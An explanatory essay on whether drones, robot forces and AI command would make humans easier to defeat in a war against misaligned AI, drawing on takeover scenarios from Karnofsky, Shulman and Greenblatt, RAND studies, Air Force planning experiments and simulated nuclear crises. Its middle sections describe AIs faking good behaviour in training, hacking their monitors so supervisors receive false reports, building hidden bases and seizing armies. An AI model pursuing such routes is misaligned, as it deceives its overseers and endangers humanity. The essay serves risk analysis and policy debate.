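# Would AI-run militaries make humans easier to defeat? Drones, robot forces and delegated command

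## What would it mean for humans to lose a war to AI?

A war between humans and artificial intelligence (AI) is a hypothetical conflict in which AI systems use force, or the threat of it, to take power from people. Researchers discuss it because companies are building more capable AI systems without an agreed method for controlling what goals those systems pursue, and because armed forces are handing more of their scouting, shooting and planning to software.

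The military shift to drones and AI is well under way. Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command meant to bring the American military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. The target date for the command's first usable capability is 1 October 2027 (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). International rules have not kept up. A treaty conference in Geneva decided in November 2026 to keep working for two more years but did not start on binding rules (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

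Generals want these machines for use against other people, but the enemy could also be a misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its makers and users did not intend and would reject. An automated army might give such a system most of what it needed to win. The army might also make little difference, if the system could win without it or if the machines stayed under human control.

### What counts as losing

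Humans lose a war to AI when they permanently lose the power to overrule AI systems, whether by switching them off, changing their instructions or taking back what they hold. This outcome is also called an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control that humans cannot reverse by force or any other means.

Overruling machines takes less control than steering every one of them. A government that lets software run its air defences can still overrule the software as long as somebody can shut it down and keep it off.

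*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the literature and complains that writers often leave "loss of control" undefined. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This covers more than war, because under this definition people can lose control through AI-caused disruption alone, with no AI gaining anything. If faulty software wrecked a country's food supply, that country would have lost a good deal of control, but it would not have lost a war, because nobody would have beaten it and it could rebuild.

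Their survey also cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes three ways AI could disempower people. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over humans. In incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get what they want. In disenfranchisement, they play the key role in deciding humanity's future. A lost war could end in any of these, though only domination looks much like an occupation.

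Humans could lose a war to AI without going extinct, though writers on AI risk often group the two outcomes together. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, class both human extinction and permanent disempowerment as existential risks, since humanity could recover from neither. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a philosophy paper on artificial general intelligence, finds it especially plausible to call a takeover an ethical catastrophe if humanity loses control over its own future, which could happen with billions of people still alive. The distinction also matters militarily, because a force equipped to leave everyone unable to resist may be unsuited to killing everyone, and vice versa.

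Whether humans have lost a war depends on whether they can recover, not on how bad one battle was. Grey and Segerie use "catastrophic" only for harms that reach roughly a tenth of the world's population and still allow recovery, and they give the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, as a historical example. By that measure, AI systems could destroy an army or hold a city for months without having won the war.

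Two other kinds of defeat transfer power from some humans to others. When one state beats another with AI-guided weapons, the winning government can still order its machines to stop. So can people who seize power in a coup using AI they command. *Misalignment or misuse?* treats that danger separately from takeover by the AI itself, and warns that whoever controlled such a system would hold unparalleled power. The result might be just as bad for everyone else. The distinction would also become less clear if a dictator came to depend on an AI he could no longer overrule, because he would then have lost along with his subjects.

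### The machines, and who decides

A drone is an uncrewed vehicle built for a narrow task such as scouting or striking, and steered by a person or by software. Paul Scharre, who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that pilots remotely control most of the drones in Ukraine.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This is close to the Pentagon's definition, which also covers weapons that an operator can override. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes that definition in full, though it may change because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive. One apparent example of an autonomous weapon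 is the V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that searches an area for something to hit) that Russia deployed in February 2025. It can reportedly pick and attack a target with its radio link jammed. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the V2U and the Israeli Harpy, which has hunted radar transmitters since the early 1990s without anything that a present-day reader would call AI.

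Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can depend on what it is able to do or on what its owners let it do. The Altius, a drone made by the American arms company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission alone. In 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator must still make the final call on each attack, and Just Security accordingly describes a potentially autonomous weapon that people run as semi-autonomous. At the close of the 2026 talks of the UN expert group on such weapons, its chair said, "What matters is what a system is capable of doing," according to a machine-made United Nations transcript. The chair's test is the better one for a war against AI, because an AI that had seized the drones would have no reason to obey a rule that someone must approve each strike. It could ignore the rule unless engineers had built the approval step into hardware that it could not get around.

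Military writers describe the human's role in terms of a loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), written for members of the US Congress, sets out the standard versions. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack, as the Altius operator does. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself, but a person can watch and halt it. US Navy warships have an air-defence mode that works roughly this way. Once the crew turns it on, the system detects incoming missiles and shoots them down. With a human out of the loop, a person can neither approve nor halt an attack, and the V2U seems to work this way. A sailor who has a stop switch but too little time to use it is officially on the loop but can't stop the attack, so "out of the loop" is best used for any case where people can neither approve nor stop an attack in time.

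A swarm is many drones that share information and adjust to one another. Scharre says that 10,000 drones hunting together are very different from 10,000 hunting independently. Armies have squads, platoons and companies because no commander could give orders directly to 10,000 soldiers. A swarm would not have that limit, and could attack from several sides at once or close a gap as soon as it opened. Anduril advertises an early version in which teams of cheap drones work under one human operator.

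A general-purpose robot force is a set of machines that together can fight, hold ground, move supplies, repair and build with little or no human labour, which makes it much more than a swarm. No country has one. The clearest statement of ambition comes from Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister. He launched an "Army of Robots" project in September 2026 and hopes eventually to replace the infantry, according to Military Times' *Ukraine’s former defense minister launches ‘Manhattan Project’ for killer robots* (2026).

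Strategic AI plans and directs campaigns, or advises the people who do, whereas other military AI steers a single weapon. The company Scale AI promotes something like strategic AI, which it calls "agentic warfare", in which software agents digest incoming reports and offer commanders courses of action. For now, the most capable AI and autonomous weapons seem to be separate, at least in America. The Congressional Research Service (2026) wrote in April that the US defence department was not publicly known to be using any frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general systems, inside an autonomous weapon. This separation matters because a weapon like the Harpy cannot plot against anyone. The danger requires a capable AI with weapons within its reach, and how close it gets to them depends on delegation, which means handing military decisions, or the means to enforce them, from people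 to software.

### The chance of an attempt and the chance of success

For humans to lose, AI systems have to attempt a takeover and the attempt has to work. In symbols:

P(humans lose) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) outlines an argument that AI systems are likely to try to disempower humans. Future systems may outthink people and act towards goals. If those goals differ from ours, the systems may achieve them better by disempowering whoever is trying to control them. A smart enough system could fake good behaviour during training until it was strong enough to stop pretending. The paper describes the case for expecting this as reasonable, unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it. However, Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and concluded that it leaves little room for near-certainty either way: power-seeking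 by misaligned AI might be a grave threat to humanity's future, or no threat at all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) still cites her conclusion.

Military automation has little bearing on that dispute, because buying drones does not change an AI system's goals. It mainly affects the second factor, the system's ability to pursue those goals.

Giving AI control of military forces would mainly affect whether it could win a war against humans, but it could also make such a war more likely. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that the pressures of war make speed and autonomy look more valuable, and so raise the risk that armed forces deploy misaligned systems. An AI that was biding its time would also be more willing to act once its chances of winning improved.

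"Easier to defeat" here means easier than in the same world without automated forces, where the same AI systems, with the same aims, would face soldiers and crewed vehicles. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that AI systems try to defeat humanity, and that automated forces raise their chance of success from 30% to 60%. The overall chance of losing doubles, from 3% to 6%. If success were 99% likely either way, automation would barely change the chance of losing, though humanity's position would be far worse.

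Automating militaries would make the most difference if a war between humans and AI would otherwise be close. When BBC Science Focus asked Scharre about humanity's chances if an AI declared war, he replied, "could chimpanzees win a war against humans?" The analogy comes from a magazine interview and proves nothing, but if it is right, humans would lose whether or not their militaries were automated. The effect of automation therefore depends largely on whether a hostile AI would need existing forces at all.

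### How automation could tip the balance

The most obvious way AI-run militaries would make humans easier to defeat is by giving a hostile AI weapons. Turning a human army requires persuading, deceiving or frightening a great many soldiers, whereas a networked robot force takes its orders as data. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, a misaligned system inside the military would gain sensitive information, the power to issue commands, and more freedom to pursue hidden aims.

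Automation could also leave humans without forces of their own. Fedorov wants to spare Ukrainian lives, and putting a robot in a trench instead of a soldier does that. But a country that no longer trains infantry has none to call on if the robots turn against it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that commanders who compare AI with human operators will inevitably conclude that AI should replace the humans. "Inevitably" is too strong, since Scharre reports a firm belief within the US military in keeping humans in the loop. The paper is more convincing when it points out that human soldiers can disobey. If enough people are replaced, nobody will be in a position to do what Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. Petrov, a Soviet watch officer, saw his screens report five American missiles on their way and correctly told his superiors that the system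 was malfunctioning.

Finally, events could move too fast for people to stop. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading when automated systems cause sudden price swings, but Scharre notes that war has no equivalent. He expects machine-speed fighting along a whole front to be several decades away.

These dangers do not always occur together. A country that buys a million drones and keeps all its infantry has given a hostile AI weapons to seize, but it has not disarmed itself. A warship's missile defence fires too fast for its crew to check each shot, but it could not be used to capture a capital.

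### What a victor has to do

To win a war, any side, human or not, has to find the enemy, strike, hold ground, keep its forces supplied, repair what breaks and replace what it loses. Finding and striking the enemy is enough for a raid, but a takeover has to last, so the winner must be able to do all of these things for as long as anyone might fight back.

Machines are further along with some of these tasks than with others. Drones already find and strike targets. Robots are also taking on more supply work. Ukraine's ground robots carried out more than 25,000 logistics and evacuation missions in August 2026, over three times January's figure, though Military Times adds that a human operator almost always controlled them. Holding ground still takes people. The Indian Express' *Sacked Ukranian defence minister launches ‘Army of Robots’ initiative* points out that soldiers have to go in and secure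 the position even after assaults that use only ground robots.

Repair and replacement get the least attention. In October 2026 the US Army listed the autonomous equipment it wants in the field by fiscal year 2028, and The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reproduces the list. It includes reconnaissance, artillery and other fires, combat vehicles, resupply boats and machines for breaching obstacles, but no machines for repairing or manufacturing other machines. An AI without human workers would need machines that do both, along with electricity and working computers. The ability to keep all of this going is called self-sufficiency.

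A hostile AI might not have to do everything itself. It could get people to drive trucks and run factories by paying, deceiving or threatening them, and if this worked, it could manage with far fewer robots.

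## Would a hostile AI need an army that humans had already built?

An AI system that wanted power but had no weapons would have to get some. It could take over machines that people had already built for war, or build its own forces.

Some people who think AI is extremely dangerous still expect robot armies to make little difference. They are thinking of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything. It could manufacture its own drones and use human helpers until they were ready, so an existing army would help it only a little. Armed forces also mostly want software that keeps a missile on course or recognises a camouflaged tank, which is very different from software that can scheme. On this view, humanity's fate depends on whether developers notice bad behaviour early enough to correct it, and buying more robots doesn't affect that.

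Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives robot armies a bigger role. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours about a scenario he calls a "sudden robot coup", in which the United States and China each build a vast autonomous army to compete with the other, and the armies then seize power. The AIs would not need to be very superhuman to do this, he said, because they would already control the military. They might succeed even while the robots still looked weaker than the human army, if cyberattacks confused the human response.

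He returned to the idea in August 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*. This time he imagined AIs all over the world suddenly using "the robot army" together, so that a warning would come too late for anything except shutting down the computers. He put the chance of an AI takeover by 2040, with or without a robot army, at around 35% to 40%.

Greenblatt thinks there are several such routes. He told 80,000 Hours that they include inventing far superior weapons and persuading people to act against their own interests, though he was unsure whether persuasion that powerful is possible. He also said that people disagree widely about how much thinking ability helps with a takeover and how much physical obstacles would slow one down. If thinking ability is nearly enough by itself, an existing army would only make a takeover easier, but otherwise the army may be most of what a hostile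 AI lacks.

### Starting without an army

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky's 2022 post on Cold Takes, makes the best-known argument that AI could win without an army that humans had already built. Karnofsky deliberately assumes AIs that are about as capable as people, rather than superintelligent, and that can do whatever a person can do working remotely from a computer. He also assumes that they want to overthrow humanity and cooperate to do it, so his argument is only about whether they would succeed.

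The first step is numbers. Training an AI takes far more computation than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level system will own enough computers to run a great many copies. Karnofsky takes his figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing power such a system would need. He supposes that it arrives around 2036, that training it takes 10^30 calculations, and that each copy then needs 10^14 calculations a second:

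10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

The same computers could therefore run roughly 300 million copies for a year, over 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more cheaply, which might bring their number into the billions.

The exact number of copies isn't crucial. Karnofsky assumes a running cost one-tenth of the report's central estimate. At the report's running cost, with his training cost unchanged, there would be about 30 million copies, still more than ten times the size of the American forces. He notes that using the report's central estimates throughout would give more copies than his own figures do.

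The second step is to find a secure base. Most of the copies would run in a few large data centres, which people could unplug or bomb if they realised what was happening. So the AIs would mostly behave themselves at first, much as rebels avoid small uprisings that are bound to fail, while looking for somewhere safe to run servers and factories. Karnofsky calls this an "AI headquarters". They might persuade, pay or threaten people into renting property for them. They might also hack the company that owned them, so that its data centre appeared to be running the company's work.

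The AIs would acquire weapons last. From their base, they could build military equipment in bulk, develop new kinds of weapon, or break into enough computers to disable the other side's equipment. At first, they would only need to be dangerous enough that governments hesitated to attack them, as governments hesitate to attack many small countries today.

An automated army would help most with the second step. Karnofsky says in Cold Takes that AIs already operating lots of drones and other military equipment could find it fairly straightforward to defend some territory. He expects AIs to end up running such equipment by default, but doesn't think they strictly need to. Still, AIs are easiest to stop before they have a base, so skipping that period would be a large advantage for AIs no cleverer than the people hunting them.

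Keeping AI scarce might not prevent this either. If governments allowed only a few human-level AIs to run, the world would still be full of computers that could run more. An escaped AI could copy itself onto rented or hacked machines, with little competition for them. Karnofsky thinks this could in many ways be more dangerous than a world where AIs were everywhere.

The base is also the least certain part of the story. Human allies would have to keep it secret, and a factory making military robots needs deliveries, electricity and a lot of space. Karnofsky calls his account of this stage speculative and offers it as a set of examples. He argues more broadly that a huge population of capable AIs would find some way past such obstacles, and that people should not count on any particular method of stopping them.

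*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a critique from the same year, finds his conclusion plausible but says he leaves out geopolitics. At 2021 prices, 10^30 calculations would cost about $10 trillion, or a tenth of the world's yearly output. Cotra expected that by 2040 nobody would spend more than about $100 billion on a single training run. Computing should get cheaper, but with so much at stake a government would probably help pay for the system and direct its use. Rival governments might try to steal it, or attack the project before it was finished.

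The critique also questions whether anyone could use hundreds of millions of new workers within about a year. An invention has to go through prototyping, trials, regulatory approval and manufacturing before it is useful, and extra thinkers can't speed up some of those stages much. However, the critique does not consider such large numbers essential to the case for an AI takeover.

Both objections make existing forces look more important. A government that had paid for human-level AI during an arms race might well use it for drones and weapons research. It might also house the project in a fortified site with its own power supply and an isolated staff, which, according to the critique, would make an obvious headquarters for the AIs. Bringing geopolitics into Karnofsky's story therefore makes his AIs more likely to start inside the armed forces. The delays that slow new medicines would also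 slow new weapons, and an AI building its own army would have to stay hidden throughout them.

### Attacking early or waiting

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview with the podcast host Patel, the researcher Carl Shulman described two versions of an AI takeover. In both, the AIs first hack the computers that train and monitor them, so their supervisors keep receiving favorable reports about systems they no longer control. Shulman thinks people could lose at this point, well before any fighting. The AIs can then either strike early or wait.

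An AI that strikes early has a lot of thinking ability but very little equipment, so it will favour methods that depend on knowledge. It could break into computers, steal money and hire people who didn't know whom they were working for. But Shulman says that nobody builds a national army by stealing tens of billions of dollars. The AI would need a threat terrible enough to make governments hesitate to destroy its servers. He doesn't think such a threat would be enough to take over everything, but it could hold off a counterattack while the AI had robots built.

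The AI could also look for allies. It might offer its technology to a country falling behind in the AI race and ask for factories and servers in return. Patel hoped that no government would be stupid enough to agree. Shulman replied that a government might agree because it feared that another would if it refused. He compared this to the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire. Most of the fighters who overthrew the Aztecs were locals with their own grievances, and the Spanish gradually subjugated these allies too.

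In this version, the AI needs enough people to give in, and they can instead call its bluff, turn down its offers or change sides. This route to power is therefore much less certain than already having an army.

An AI has an easier time if it waits, doing nothing openly hostile while people build more factories, computers and robots, and eventually an automated military larger than any human force. Then someone gives that military an order and, in Shulman's words, "the order is not obeyed". The takeover might involve very little fighting, since by then people would have nothing that could defeat the machines.

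Shulman thinks that governments would build such an army if they distrusted each other enough. A country a year or two ahead of its rivals can put off the dangerous step. When the race is close, each government may rush ahead for fear of being helpless against a rival that goes first. He adds that a formal army might not be necessary, because if AIs ran a huge robot industry, they could use that instead.

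So the first version makes no use of an existing army, while the second relies on one for almost everything. A hostile AI would have reasons to choose either. Waiting should make it stronger, but also gives people more time to discover what it is planning. It might also act early because it expects its developers to replace it with a newer system that has different aims. Greenblatt, speaking to 80,000 Hours, added that it might be impatient.

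He would like to force misaligned AIs to move early. If safety methods improved faster than AI capabilities, a hostile system would see its chances shrinking and have to act before it was ready, and people might catch it and learn from the attempt. Building a robot army works against this plan because the AI's chances improve while it waits, as long as the army keeps growing and the AI expects to control it.

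The world might get some warning before a late takeover. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026, Patel argued that misbehaving AIs would cause smaller disasters first, and that people would insist on a solution after an AI had killed a thousand people. A deadly accident with a military AI could have the same effect, so early automation might make a takeover less likely. Greenblatt agreed that there would probably be alarming incidents, but he could also imagine the United States and China knowing that they had not fixed the underlying problem and carrying on because neither wanted to fall behind.

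### Robots that nobody built for war

A hostile AI might find useful machines in the civilian world too. In October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 430* about security flaws in robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. He said a superintelligence could take over every Unitree robot and use them for surveillance and coordinated operations (Clark, 2025).

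*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), from the American think tank RAND, also warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving an enemy. These robots include cars and delivery drones, but not machines that states build for war. In the paper's worst cases, a hostile state or a misaligned AI uses hijacked machines to attack a major port while driverless vehicles block the roads that emergency crews need. Repairs might then be slow, because robots would have taken over many of the jobs where people learn the necessary skills.

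If robots like these become common, an automated army adds less to the danger, because a hostile AI would have other machines to use. But hijacked cars and household robots would be much better at causing chaos than at winning a war. They have no armour and few carry weapons, so they could not protect a data centre from soldiers with artillery. The most serious scenarios also require robots that move and handle objects far better than most do now. Vermeer and colleagues think the benefits of robots will outweigh the risks in most settings, and that existing security practices could reduce the risks if people applied them properly.

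A hostile AI might not have to capture a whole army, either. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, which is about people seizing power, notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from stepping in. An AI would probably need more than that, because the rest of the army might accept a new human government once it was in place, but would have much more reason to fight on if soldiers learned that a machine had seized the capital.

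### What an AI would need to kill everyone

Michael Vermeer, lead author on RAND's robot paper, also led a RAND project on whether AI could cause human extinction, which he summarised in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, May 2025). His team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and looked at nuclear war, disease and climate change. They concluded that nuclear war would most likely leave survivors, while an AI might be able to kill everyone through disease or climate change, though with immense difficulty.

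The team identified four things that an AI would need:

1. It would have to make human extinction its objective.
2. It would have to gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
3. It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough to succeed.
4. It would have to keep going without human support, because finishing off the survivors would take further work after society collapsed.

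The team judged that an AI lacking any of these four would fail. Vermeer nevertheless thinks it plausible that somebody could create an AI with all of them, perhaps without meaning to.

The project did not examine whether AI could take control of a world that still had people in it, which should be easier than killing everyone. Scientific American gives the example of a disease that killed 99.99% of the people it could reach, which would leave more than 800,000 survivors. The survivors would still have lost the war if AI systems kept them from rebuilding.

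If the aim is takeover rather than extinction, the first requirement is only that the AI wants control. An automated army would meet much of the second requirement, since it is a physical system that can overpower people without exotic weapons. It would also make the third easier to meet, because governments would build the machines willingly and the AI would only have to hide how it intended to use them.

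The army would help less with the fourth requirement, since drones cannot repair or copy themselves. But an AI that took control while most people were still alive could make some of them work for it, and could take as long as it liked to replace those workers with machines.

### How capable is the attacker?

People can agree about all these mechanisms and still disagree about robot armies because they are imagining different attackers. The numbers below illustrate this, but they are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. Each percentage is the chance that a takeover succeeds once the AI attempts it. A modest AI is about as capable as the one Karnofsky describes, an overwhelming AI is a superintelligence, and a strong AI is in between.

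| Attacker | Without a robot army | With a robot army | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest AI | 5% | 35% | 30 points |
| Strong AI | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| Overwhelming AI | 95% | 97% | 2 points |

Suppose that somebody is unsure what kind of AI would attack, and gives the three possibilities weights of 40%, 30% and 30%. The overall chances of success are:

Without the army: (0.4 × 5%) + (0.3 × 40%) + (0.3 × 95%) = 42.5%

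With the army: (0.4 × 35%) + (0.3 × 70%) + (0.3 × 97%) = 64.1%

A second person is nearly certain that the attacker would be overwhelming, and uses weights of 5%, 5% and 90%. The chances are then 87.8% without the army and 92.6% with it. Both people accept every number in the table, but the first thinks robot armies add about 22 percentage points to the danger and the second thinks they add about five.

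Even someone who expects humans to lose has a reason to care about robot armies. The second person gave humans only a 12.2% chance of holding out, and the army cuts this to 7.4%, a fall of about five points, or nearly two-fifths of the original chance. The first person's figure falls by almost the same proportion, from 57.5% to 35.9%. This partly reflects the two points that I gave to an overwhelming attacker. If the army were no use to such an attacker, the second person's figure would still fall by about a quarter.

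The weights should reflect how capable the AI is when it attacks. Someone could be sure that AI will one day be overwhelming and still expect a weaker AI to make the first serious attempt. A modestly capable AI that expected its developers to replace it soon might gamble on a 35% chance of success but not on a 5% chance.

The table also treats the attacker's ability and the army as separate, though they may not be. In Shulman's second version, the AI is overwhelming partly because people have spent years building robots for it. For that AI, the two-point difference in the bottom row leaves out most of the army's effect.

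Much then depends on how long AI stays at the modest and strong levels. Greenblatt told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expects AI to automate AI research around 2031, and probably to outdo people at every job within a year of that. If he is right, the period in which a robot army would help an attacker most could be short, and the attacker would gain little from armies that were still mostly human at the time. If progress is slower, AIs that need an army to win could exist for many years alongside armies they might be able to seize.

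## Can AI commanders outpace human decision-makers?

People who expect an AI to out-command any human general may mean that it would decide faster, direct more units at once, or make better choices. Any one of these could be true without the others. A warship's missile defence system, for example, reacts quickly but cannot work out where the fleet should go.

### Where speed pays

Software can read a sensor report and send an order in a fraction of a second, while a human staff has to read, talk, draft and sleep. How much this matters depends on how much of an operation consists of deciding:

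speed-up = total time ÷ (total time − time spent deciding)

Suppose a missile engagement lasts 60 seconds and the crew spends 50 of them deciding. If software decided instantly, the engagement would take 10 seconds, 6 times faster. Now suppose a ground operation takes 24 hours and the staff spends 4 of them planning. With instant planning it would take 20 hours, only 1.2 times faster, because trucks still have to drive and troops have to cross rivers.

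Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. As a result, very fast AI may be worth little more than fairly fast AI. An AI that took ten minutes to plan the ground operation would make the whole operation 1.19 times faster, almost the same speedup as an instant planner would give.

The formula leaves out the enemy, though. If one side can change its plan every hour and the other needs four hours to respond, the slower side will keep responding to a situation that no longer exists. But the faster side benefits only if its units can act on a new plan within the hour, which is much easier for aircraft already in the air than for an armoured column waiting for fuel.

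Some Chinese scholars write of a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat becomes too fast for people to control and machines take over the decisions. Scharre, who described the idea to 80,000 Hours, sees automatic missile defence as a small existing area of machine warfare that could slowly grow to cover a whole front. People would then be like coaches on the sidelines, able to change the general instructions but not to intervene during play.

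The speed formula suggests that people would lose control of some military tasks sooner than others. This could happen early in missile defence, jamming and hacking, which involve little waiting for troops or vehicles to move. Capturing a city could stay slow enough for a human general to follow, however clever the software, unless the machines used to capture it also became much faster.

### Flash war

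Speed could also drag both sides into a war that neither wanted. Scharre calls this a "flash war", after the flash crashes that automated trading has caused on stock markets. In the best-known crash, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones Industrial Average was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, on the day. Trading programs were reacting to one another faster than people could work out what was happening. A Chicago exchange's software helped to stop the fall by pausing trading in an important futures contract for five seconds.

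A military version might start when one side's drones jam a patrol. The other side's software treats the jamming as the start of an attack and fires on the drones, and the first side's software responds by launching missiles. Each program might be doing exactly what its owners told it to do. Armies have no equivalent of a financial exchange's circuit breaker, and they can't cancel a missile strike afterwards as an exchange can cancel a bad trade.

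Scharre thinks human control is especially important for preventing escalation, because people can follow vague orders. A soldier can make sense of an order to defend himself but not start a war. Scharre isn't sure that AI systems would understand the consequences of their actions in the same way.

A flash war between states could happen even if every AI involved was loyal, so it would not be an AI takeover. But a misaligned AI inside one of the armies could deliberately start one to weaken both sides.

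### Directing ten thousand units

Armies have layers of command because one person can direct only a limited number of subordinates, a number called the span of control. Scharre points out that many team sports put between five and a dozen players on the field. He says football with 100 players a side and 50 balls would need a completely different organisation.

Suppose one commander can direct five people. To lead 10,000 soldiers, an army needs 2,000 squad leaders, 400 officers above them, and further layers of 80, 16, 4 and 1. That makes 2,501 commanders in six layers. If each layer takes ten minutes to turn the order it receives into orders for the layer below, the soldiers get their instructions an hour after the general decides. Reports of what happened may take another hour to reach the general.

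An AI that could keep track of all 10,000 at once could skip the layers and send every unit its own order. Nobody in the middle could misunderstand, delay or refuse that order. The AI would still need working radio links, and where an enemy jammed them, the units would have to decide for themselves.

The best evidence about scale concerns office staff rather than soldiers. The Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, is the Pentagon's main AI targeting software. It puts satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on one map, marks possible targets and suggests which forces should strike them. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes an assessment of exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. According to the assessment, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched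 the performance of the American cell in the Iraq war, which had more than 2,000.

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the project, has said that before they had such software, his people spent 97% of their time collecting data and only 3% analysing it. If software did all the collecting, they would be about 33 times faster by the speed formula (100 ÷ 3). Cukor's figures come from an interview, not a measurement, but they suggest how a staff could shrink enormously even if the software were no cleverer than the people it replaced.

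The assessment compares an exercise with a real war, and it covers only finding and assigning targets. No army is publicly known to have let a single AI direct thousands of units in battle.

### Can AI make better plans?

An AI might also make better decisions than people. It can compare more options than a staff has time for, practise in more simulated battles than a general could in a lifetime, and remember everything it has read. The US Air Force tested part of this in 2025 in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH).

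The second experiment, in the summer, covered only choosing the best available weapon for a target that somebody had already identified. Six companies and a group of Air Force engineers wrote software for it, according to DefenseScoop. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software was about as accurate as people, and that two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

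Around 300 solutions per problem is far more than a commander could read in a battle. If software sorts them, it makes most of the decision before a person sees anything.

In the third experiment, held in the autumn, American, Canadian and British personnel had to produce whole courses of action, as did the software. The problems included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft away from a damaged base and protecting a disabled navy ship. In the official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that people typically took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans met that standard.

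The comparison favoured the AI tools. The 97% figure is for the best of several tools, while the 48% figure is for the people as a group. Colonel John Ohlund, whose team led the experiment, gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately taken people outside their normal training, giving them one hour to solve the problems and about 20 pages of documents to absorb beforehand. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The developers of the best tool had reworked all the spreadsheets and written briefings so that their software could process them.

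Producing courses of action is also just one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing a plan that units can carry out. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. Organisers had to add the effects of weather by hand. The scores rate proposed plans, so they do not show how well the software would cope once an enemy reacted.

DASH therefore supports the claim about speed better than the claim about good choices. Even the extra speed doesn't always help much. If an airstrike takes four hours from order to impact, saving 18 minutes makes it 1.08 times faster, but those 18 minutes matter far more to a pilot who is low on fuel and needs somewhere to land.

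### Language models in simulated crises

Strategic AI would also have to predict what an opponent will do next. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games with 329 turns in all, and no humans took part.

On each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, and their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the game simulated an accident by replacing a model's action with a more extreme one, and only that model was told about the accident.

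In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield rather than for destroying a country. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the accident rule escalated a less extreme choice. No model offered even a minimal concession, including when it was losing.

The models often judged each other correctly, but they could be badly wrong at the decisive moment. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 and mistook GPT-5.2's restraint for weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened an all-out nuclear attack and won. Against the other two models, GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline but won 75% of those with one. Claude won all of its games without a deadline but only 33% of those with one. Someone who tested GPT-5.2 only without a deadline might have wrongly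 concluded that it would avoid violence.

The rules may explain some of the aggression. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a side that lost enough territory lost the game, so conceding was usually a bad move. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines had different storylines, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of time pressure. He says 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding, and he expected newer models to replace these three soon.

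AIs played both sides, so the win rates don't show whether any of them would beat a human leader. Payne cites a 2024 experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues that put language models and national security experts through a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts.

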